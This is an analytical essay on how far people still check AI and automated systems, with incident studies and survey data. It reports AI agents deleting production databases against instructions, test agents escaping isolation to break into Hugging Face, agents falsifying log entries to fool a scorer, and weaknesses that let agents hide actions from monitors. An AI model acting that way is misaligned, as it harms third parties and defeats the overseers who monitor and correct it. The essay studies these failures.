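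The Japanese clothing-rental company airCloset runs one of the most nearly closed loops. Ryan explains in *Human-on-the-Loop* that one AI reviews each change to an internal platform, another makes the repairs, and the system merges the result once it meets preset conditions. The system handles 769 pull requests a month. Spending three minutes on each would take one person a little under two hours every working day, so someone could realistically watch this loop, but nobody could do the same at 30,000 changes a day.

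### AI that helps to build AI

The loops inside AI companies matter most to the argument about AI systems building their successors. According to *The 80% Threshold* (2026), Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production systems in May, and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much of the loop runs without people. If a researcher designs an experiment, Claude writes all the code for it, and the researcher decides what to do with the result, Claude's share is 100% even though a person made every important decision. Eight times as much code may also not mean eight times as much progress, since agents can write long programs for small purposes.

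In a later and more relevant measure, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also stated that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous, and people supervised even the parts that Claude led.

Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figure, and if newer models overrate themselves more than older ones did, the growth would look larger than it was. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to attribute to this bias alone without evidence. But researchers could easily rate a random sample of the projects themselves, without seeing the model's ratings, and publish how often the two matched.

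The figure also doesn't measure how good the supervision is. It would count both a researcher who reads every result from one Claude-led project and a researcher who supervises 20 such projects and reads the summaries. The first is a real checkpoint, but the second may be closer to the reviewer with forty pull requests to clear in a morning.

OpenAI uses a different standard. In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI judged this from its own measurements.

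People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it understates how often the agents need help. If they completed 60 out of 100 such tasks and had help on 33 of those, they would have completed only 27 alone. An intervention could be anything from supplying a missing password to making a correction that saved the project. Only the second kind suggests that removing the person would let bad research through.

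Both companies' figures show that by the end of summer 2026 agents had taken over much of the generation, but verification and the choice of questions still depended on people, so neither company's figures show a closed research loop. This is consistent with the two agent-run research projects whose results the original researchers rejected. The quality of the remaining supervision also matters more, because researchers now mostly judge work they once did themselves.

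### Mathematics, with and without a proof checker

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

Ordinary proofs leave people much more work than Lean proofs, which a computer can check. If an expert needed ten hours to check each ordinary proof, checking all 722 would take 7,220 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and the expert might still overlook a gap.

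A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean. A person also has to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

Mathematics is therefore close to the ideal case for an automated verifier and a poor guide to most other research. A computer can't prove the result of an AI training experiment from first principles. A mathematical error on a website also does little harm until somebody relies on it, whereas a flaw in a new model's training may affect everything the model does.

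### Where a person still decides

The table shows who does each job in the loops whose arrangements are clearest. The Claude Ship row assumes the loosest settings the product allows.

| Loop | Who generates | Who verifies | Who deploys | Where a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Ship | Programmers or agents | Tests, Code Review and Claude Approvals | GitHub, automatically | Writing the approval policy |
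| Claude Code team | Claude, about 90% of the code | Tests and several Claude reviewers | A merge queue and a gradual release | Medium- and high-risk changes |
| Vercel's largest repository | Programmers and agents | Automatic checks and a Gemini classifier for 58% of changes | Automatic merge for low-risk changes | High-risk changes |
| Intercom | Agents, for over 93% of changes | AI alone for over 19% of changes | Automatic release, about 12 minutes after a merge | Changes that AI may not approve |
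| airCloset's internal platform | Agents | One AI, while another makes repairs | Automatic merge | Setting the conditions, and stepping in |
| Anthropic's AI research | Claude leads 26% of the work | Claude and researchers | Researchers, with agents' help | Supervision of all measured work |
| OpenAI's research intern | Agents, on tasks that people define | Researchers and automatic tests | Researchers | Priorities, and help during many tasks |
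| OpenAI's mathematics | An unreleased model | Lean, for many of the results | OpenAI, by publishing | What to publish, and whether a result matters |

The last column can overstate human control. On GitHub, a bot's approval can satisfy a rule that every change needs one approval. If a team wrote this rule when all its reviewers were people, the rule may no longer guarantee that a person reviews each change. Anthropic therefore advises teams to explicitly require a person's approval.

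Something similar can happen with decisions about whole products. Anthropic uses Claude to assess the security risks in the design of new projects, which saved its security staff most of the time they had spent on this work. Once the company trusted these assessments, it let teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. A person still approves each launch, but that person belongs to the team that wants to launch, so the independent part of the check is now Claude's rating.

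The Claude Code team also lacks a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals if reverts or incidents increased. Its engineers want one in place before they let more changes merge without a person.

Such a breaker would take time to react. Suppose a team merges 100 unread changes a day and normally reverts 2% of them, until a new model doubles that rate. Over five days the team would expect 20 reverts instead of 10. A breaker set to trip at 17 would have about a 78% chance of tripping in that time, and would give a false alarm in about 3% of normal five-day periods. By the end of the five days, the team would have merged 500 changes that nobody read. The delay is longer if faults take weeks to appear, and the breaker helps only if the team still has enough people who can review the changes it sends back.

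## Incidents in which no person stood between decision and effect

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also lacked a circuit breaker on the program that sent its orders to the stock market. On 1 August 2012, a fault in that program lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. This program and the one behind Australia's Robodebt scheme were ordinary software, but like the AI agents in newer failures, they put decisions into effect without a person approving them.

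### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight's program, SMARS, took large orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed American shares. No person could have approved trades at that speed, so any human check had to come earlier, when Knight's staff installed new code.

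In late July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. As a result, when the new orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending trades to the market without stopping.

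The SEC doesn't say that Knight skipped the check to save money. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code. But when Knight assessed its controls in 2011, its staff mostly listed existing ones and confirmed they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October that year, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for others like it.

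In the 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades. Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

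The technicians then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused those to malfunction too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight lost about 10 million dollars for every minute the fault ran. It later paid another 12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm also agreed to have an independent consultant review how it installed code, limited its trading and responded to incidents.

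The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A short program that compared the files on all eight servers could have done this, probably more reliably than a second technician. The SEC also criticised Knight for not automatically comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. The incident therefore shows the danger of missing verification, but provides little evidence about whether people verify better than machines.

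### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. Its software compared tax records with the income people had reported while on benefits. Tax records show income for a whole year, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the software spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights.

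Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and lived on benefits for the other half. The tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. The software would treat the 1,000 dollars in those fortnights as undeclared income and calculate a debt, although the person had reported everything correctly.

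Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming any money, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, in some cases for debts dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the debt went ahead. In Baum and Laux's terms, the government replaced a gate with a switch that only the person accused of owing money could use.

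The government removed the check to save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services, which a minister put forward as a budget measure in 2015. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings". The government had the same incentive as the firm in the example that drops a worthwhile review, because it kept the savings while the errors mostly harmed other people.

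The scheme ran for more than four years. The people who received the debts noticed the problem first, and *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, states that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government still continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Holmes also found that people had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

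According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, or nearly 2,000 dollars each on average. It agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement in 2020, after a 2019 ruling that the scheme was unlawful.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The lawyer is partly right. The commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the software as extremely rigid, with no way to depart from its rules. An official free to ask for payslips would have found many of the errors, but one told to accept the averaged figure would have approved the same debts, only more slowly. The people in charge had heard the objections and carried on, so they might well have told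 their staff to accept it.

The Australian Government promised to accept all 56 of the commission's recommendations and spend 22 million dollars on them over four years, as Mitchell reported in *Welfare to get human touch after robodebt debacle*. It also listed putting people back at the centre of human services among its reforms. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear way to seek a review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. These measures make errors easier to discover and contest, but they don't by themselves require an official to check a debt before the government demands the money.

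### Two deleted databases, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where people describe a program and an AI agent writes and runs it. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, but nothing on the platform enforced that instruction. Replit didn't yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, presumably to make building an application as simple as possible for people who weren't engineers.

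According to Lemkin, the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and he found out only afterwards. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, so the lasting damage was small. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

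A similar deletion in April 2026 affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for managing car-rental bookings. About 30 hours later, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a popular programming tool.

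Crane says his instructions told the agent not to do anything destructive unless asked. But the agent used an access key that permitted deletion. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses and didn't know it allowed anything more. Railway, which stored the data, carried out the deletion request without asking anyone to confirm it.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that when people deleted data through the company's website, they had 48 hours to undo the deletion before it took effect. The workflow Abdelwahab described in another article also delayed deletion by default. But Tom's Hardware reports that a deletion requested by a program, as an agent's would be, took effect immediately. This is probably because Railway designed its programming interface for software whose developers had already decided what it should do. Abdelwahab concedes that agents are stretching the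 assumptions behind that interface.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes but had no way to reverse it. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

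Railway later recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and said it would reassess how much each access key permits. If that delay had applied from the start, Crane could have cancelled the deletion ten minutes later and lost nothing, even though no person had approved it.

Crane wrote while his data was still missing, and he had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers. He also relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession, a text in which it listed the rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation from the conversation and its instructions, whether or not it matches what led to the action. The missing delay and the access key's permissions are better established, because Railway confirmed the first and is reviewing the second.

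### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were allowed to attack target programs inside an isolated environment and to install software packages through an internal service. They were not supposed to contact each other or reach the internet. Some of them did both, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

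Nobody approved the agents' individual actions. The checks were the isolation and a monitoring system that alerted staff to unusual activity, so people were at most on the loop. OpenAI explains in its incident report that it had switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It had also concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on staff who used agents for coding, not on research tests. The number of agents also made close human supervision impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

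The tests gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. An impossible task is an extreme case of a wrong specification, because an agent can pass only by finding a way around it.

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice what was happening:

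| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages during training, and in some cases reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May |
| 27 June | Triggered an alert about activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service, having already taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access |
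| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Triggered another alert, this time by attacking OpenAI's systems | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the tests |

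Nine days after the break-in began, and a week after it ended, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

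The decision on 27 June is the most instructive part of the timeline. An automatic monitor had raised an alert, and people had looked into it and found the right test. They could have stopped the test but judged that this wasn't necessary. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages by early July, although another team had seen some of them in May.

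The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also used exposed accounts at other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Neither report estimates the financial cost.

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI tightened its isolation and extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. This would restore the main advantage of a gate, which is that work stops if nobody acts, without requiring anyone to approve each step.

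OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitor on an incident it already understood, and doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to investigate, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each.

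The independent investigation doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside its scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This is the problem of a verifier that shares an origin with the generator, and the investigators had little alternative to using one.

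Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious cases, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. A firm that plans to review agents' actions afterwards therefore needs to keep its logs where the agents can't alter them.

### What the cases have in common

In three of the five cases, people had a warning they could have used. Knight's emails began 89 minutes before the market opened, OpenAI's June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and public criticism of Robodebt was widespread nearly three years before the scheme ended. More monitoring would have helped little unless the warnings reached someone with both the duty and the means to stop the system. Knight's technicians could have disconnected the program, but nobody had told them when to do so.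 Robodebt's recipients had good reason to stop the scheme but no power to do it, and the officials who could have stopped it were under pressure to deliver savings.

The deletions were different because a person watching live could not have reacted within nine seconds. Only a check before the action, or a delay before it became final, could have protected the data.

The damage depended heavily on whether anyone could undo it. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, though neither had known beforehand that this was possible. Knight was left with billions of dollars in unwanted shares and had to bear the loss. Hugging Face could replace its passwords but couldn't make copied source code private again. Australia could repay the money it had taken, but not undo years of distress. These cases support deciding which actions need a person's approval by whether they can be undone.

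Stopping a system also takes preparation. Knight's staff intervened, but their attempt to restore the old version made things worse because they hadn't understood the fault. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate later would have helped them more than greater authority or a faster alert.

### What cases cannot show

All five cases are in this section because something went badly wrong and no person had approved the action. They therefore can't be used to show whether human checkpoints prevent disasters.

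A wider collection of incidents would have a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 companies let agents manage their databases, 8,000 without human approval and 2,000 with it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its data in a given year. In an average year, eight companies without approval and two with it would lose data, so 80% of the incidents would lack human approval even though approval made no difference to the risk.

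Incidents also don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the tasks that agents handle safely. In the month when one agent deleted PocketOS's data, agents may have handled millions of similar tasks safely, or far fewer. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, classifies the event as an incident because it caused harm. If Railway's system had delayed the deletion and Crane had cancelled it, he would have had little reason to write about it, and the database would probably have no entry.

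The selection also leaves out disasters that people cause themselves. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the live database while trying to fix a fault late in the evening. The company lost about six hours of data, and several of its backup methods turned out not to work. An automatic check that refused to delete a live database would have prevented both this deletion and the one at PocketOS.

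Hindsight makes the missing checks look more obvious than they were. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a simple precaution that would have prevented it, as the SEC did with review by a second technician. Before the accident, Knight would have had to choose that precaution from hundreds of others, most of which would never have mattered.

These cases are also poor evidence about closed loops that have a good verifier. No separate AI system reviewed and approved the harmful action in any of them. Knight's trades and the two deletions went through without any effective check. OpenAI reports that the reviewing model it offers its customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried, but describes these experiments as preliminary. The cases show that removing human approval without replacing it can do serious damage, but they don't show that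 an automatic replacement would also have failed.

Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, which may make better data easier to collect. It could count how many deletions users cancel, separating those requested by people from those requested by agents. If users cancelled 60 of every 10,000 deletions requested by people and 30 of every 10,000 requested by agents, agents would seem to make fewer mistaken deletions. But users may watch agents' deletions less closely than their own, so Railway would also have to count the mistakes people reported after the 48 hours.

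## What surveys, company decisions and laws show about pressure on checkpoints

After the PocketOS accident, Railway added a delay to every deletion. But the economic models predict that competition will usually push firms towards fewer checks. If so, we would expect developers to report checking less and companies to loosen the rules they set for themselves.

### What developers and companies report

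Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers an online survey of 1,149 software developers around the world, conducted in October 2025. All of them had used AI at work in the past year. When asked about the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving it to the project's history), 48% agreed completely, 27% agreed somewhat and 14% disagreed.

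Sonar concludes that only 48% of developers always check AI-written code before committing it. The share of code that goes unchecked is probably smaller than the remaining 52%, because developers who "somewhat" agree that they always check probably do so most of the time. Committed code usually also goes through tests and a colleague's review before it takes effect, so skipping this check doesn't usually remove the last human checkpoint. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it probably gains customers when managers worry more about unchecked code.

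Another result from the same survey is evidence against the models. When Sonar asked how AI tools had changed developers' approach to code quality, 36% said their reviews had become more rigorous and 12% said less rigorous. For security, the figures were 37% and 7%. People don't like to admit carelessness, which may explain part of the difference. A team can also put more effort into review overall and still look less closely at each change. If it used to spend 10 hours on 100 changes and now spends 15 hours on 300, each change gets three minutes instead of six.

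Effort is one likely reason developers skip the check. In the survey, 38% said that AI-written code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. Sonar also suggests that code which looks correct but isn't reliable may lead developers to skip a thorough review. I find that less convincing, because 61% agreed that AI often produces such code, and developers who know this should be more careful. The survey is also old for this subject. Only a quarter of the developers then worked in teams or companies that regularly used agents, so most of the answers concern assistants whose code a person then saved.

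A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked directly about agents. The company Token Security commissioned it, and 418 IT and security professionals took part in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 53% said their organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. Two-thirds therefore let agents do at least some work without approval, but most of those still have people review riskier actions, as Ghanem and others recommend.

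The 13% is probably too low, because the headline figure shows that most of these organisations had agents they hadn't known about, and nobody can report how an unknown agent is supervised. Controls on known agents are also uneven. Among respondents, 38% said that a person must approve any action outside an agent's permitted scope, 24% said that the action must be logged, which usually means people find out after it has happened, and only 11% said that their systems block it automatically.

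Developers' checking looks worse when it is measured than when they report it themselves. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, and most testers approved an obviously dangerous one. These results are consistent with the surveys, because a person can look at every request and still miss the bad ones. If three-quarters of developers check their code and a check catches half the flaws, they catch 37.5% of all flaws, but a survey about habits would show only the 75%. Neither survey shows a trend. Finding one would require asking similar people the same questions every year, and preferably planting a few errors to see whether they catch them.

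### Anthropic's promise to pause

The company decision that most clearly fits the models concerns the training of whole AI models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. This worked like a gate, since a model that reached a new level had to wait until its safeguards were ready.

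Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the two-firm game, and Anthropic is itself a competing developer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

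However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It changed its policy because of competition it expected, so the case is weaker evidence of what competition had already done. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards. Even a company without rivals would have had trouble with the first and last of these. Still, Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, so rivals were part of the explanation.

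The new policy still contains some promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
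| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the case that worried Anthropic most, in which it has no clear lead and at least one rival is careless. The second row's condition is also hard to meet. If five such competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence that they had met it, which a rival may not want to share.

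In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though this does not require it to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by revising its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter discussing the same post quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed", and finds it odd to read that phrase as an exception for cases where others don't delay. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely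 believe the company broke its commitments. Either way, rivals now have less reason to rely on a voluntary promise of this kind, and so less reason to keep their own.

The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Some reports must also go to outside reviewers. Once AI can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI analyse them. It warns that AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and might be able to manipulate it. Logs that only AI reads would offer little protection against such manipulation.

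### Pauses and a cancelled release

Several decisions later in 2026 went against the prediction, at least for a time:

| Decision | What came before it | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on its model Astra (7 August) | Signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Less than four weeks before release began |
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the signs from Astra | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
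| Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training and outside security tests (reported 31 August) | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model's escape to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported in late September) | Poor results in internal tests | The planned October release |

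The financial cost of these decisions is mostly unknown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" without a figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives an outside estimate of 4 to 15 million dollars, but only for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack. OpenAI also stresses in *Pacing our model development* that the pause did not stop all research, training or products.

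The monitoring that OpenAI added may cost it more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, which over a year equals ten extra weeks of that work. A rival without such monitoring would save this every year, so a company that accepted a two-week pause could still come under pressure to cut its checks later.

The decision to slow Astra's release is better evidence against the models than the pauses are. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acted on test results, as its own written framework required, before the model had been blamed for any harm. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities. But the decision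 came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered what its other agents had done, and nobody can say whether the framework alone would have been enough to slow the release without that discovery.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, after it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The agents escaped and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

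People stopped and restarted the training, but they relied partly on AI agents to tell them whether restarting was safe. This was probably sensible, since agents can try far more attacks than a human team can, but a flaw that these agents tend to miss could have survived the pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

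OpenAI cancelled its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after people reviewed the test results, which is an example of a human checkpoint working. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up on hard tasks less often than the earlier model. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

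It may also have been good business. An agent that misreports its own work is hard to sell to a company that plans to leave it unsupervised, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms have commercial reasons not to deploy agents they can't control fits this case well, but it fits less well when customers wouldn't notice the flaw.

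Three of the five decisions followed break-ins or escapes that had already happened. This is consistent with the economic models, in which a firm takes more care once it expects to pay for failures itself. After an incident makes headlines and attracts investigators, firms expect the next one to cost them more. If the models are right, caution should fade as memory of the incident does, but a few months is too short a time to tell.

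None of these decisions brought back human approval for individual actions, either. They stopped whole training runs or releases, which are few enough for people to consider one by one. A company may well be careful about those and still leave thousands of smaller decisions to agents. Companies meanwhile kept removing everyday checkpoints, and Anthropic released Claude Ship in November, within three months of reporting its own pause.

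### Insiders who ask for a slower pace

KEYT reports that the July break-in prompted more than 1,300 senior staff at the biggest technology companies to call for tools to slow AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It adds that "pacing" is milder than "pausing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

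On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can take only the first step by itself, and Anthropic committed to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

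This testimony is useful because these people see the pressure that is only an assumption in the models. But they also have motives for giving it. A company near the front gains if everyone slows down, since its rivals then can't overtake it. Warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and "we can't stop alone" is a convenient belief for a company that would rather not stop. The staff are a little more credible than their employers on this point because many of them probably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable, although they risk little by signing a letter.

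The companies' conduct suggests that the insiders' claim is too strong. OpenAI paused alone twice. Mark Zuckerberg, who implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently manage a pause of a few weeks. If it is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause uses up a quarter of its lead, but a six-month pause would put it well behind. The claim is much more plausible for a pause of that length, which no company has tried.

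Outside evaluators don't slow anything by themselves. An evaluator who can read the logs but can't halt the work is at most on the loop, and may be out of it if the findings come months later. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI needed to fix, but they couldn't confirm that it had fixed them. Outside reports could still help by providing evidence that a company is careful. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and a competitor's own assurances are unlikely to provide it.

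### What the law asks of an overseer

A law requiring human checks could relieve companies of the fear that rivals will skip them. The best-known attempt, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

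Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The experiments and incidents already described suggest how hard each item is:

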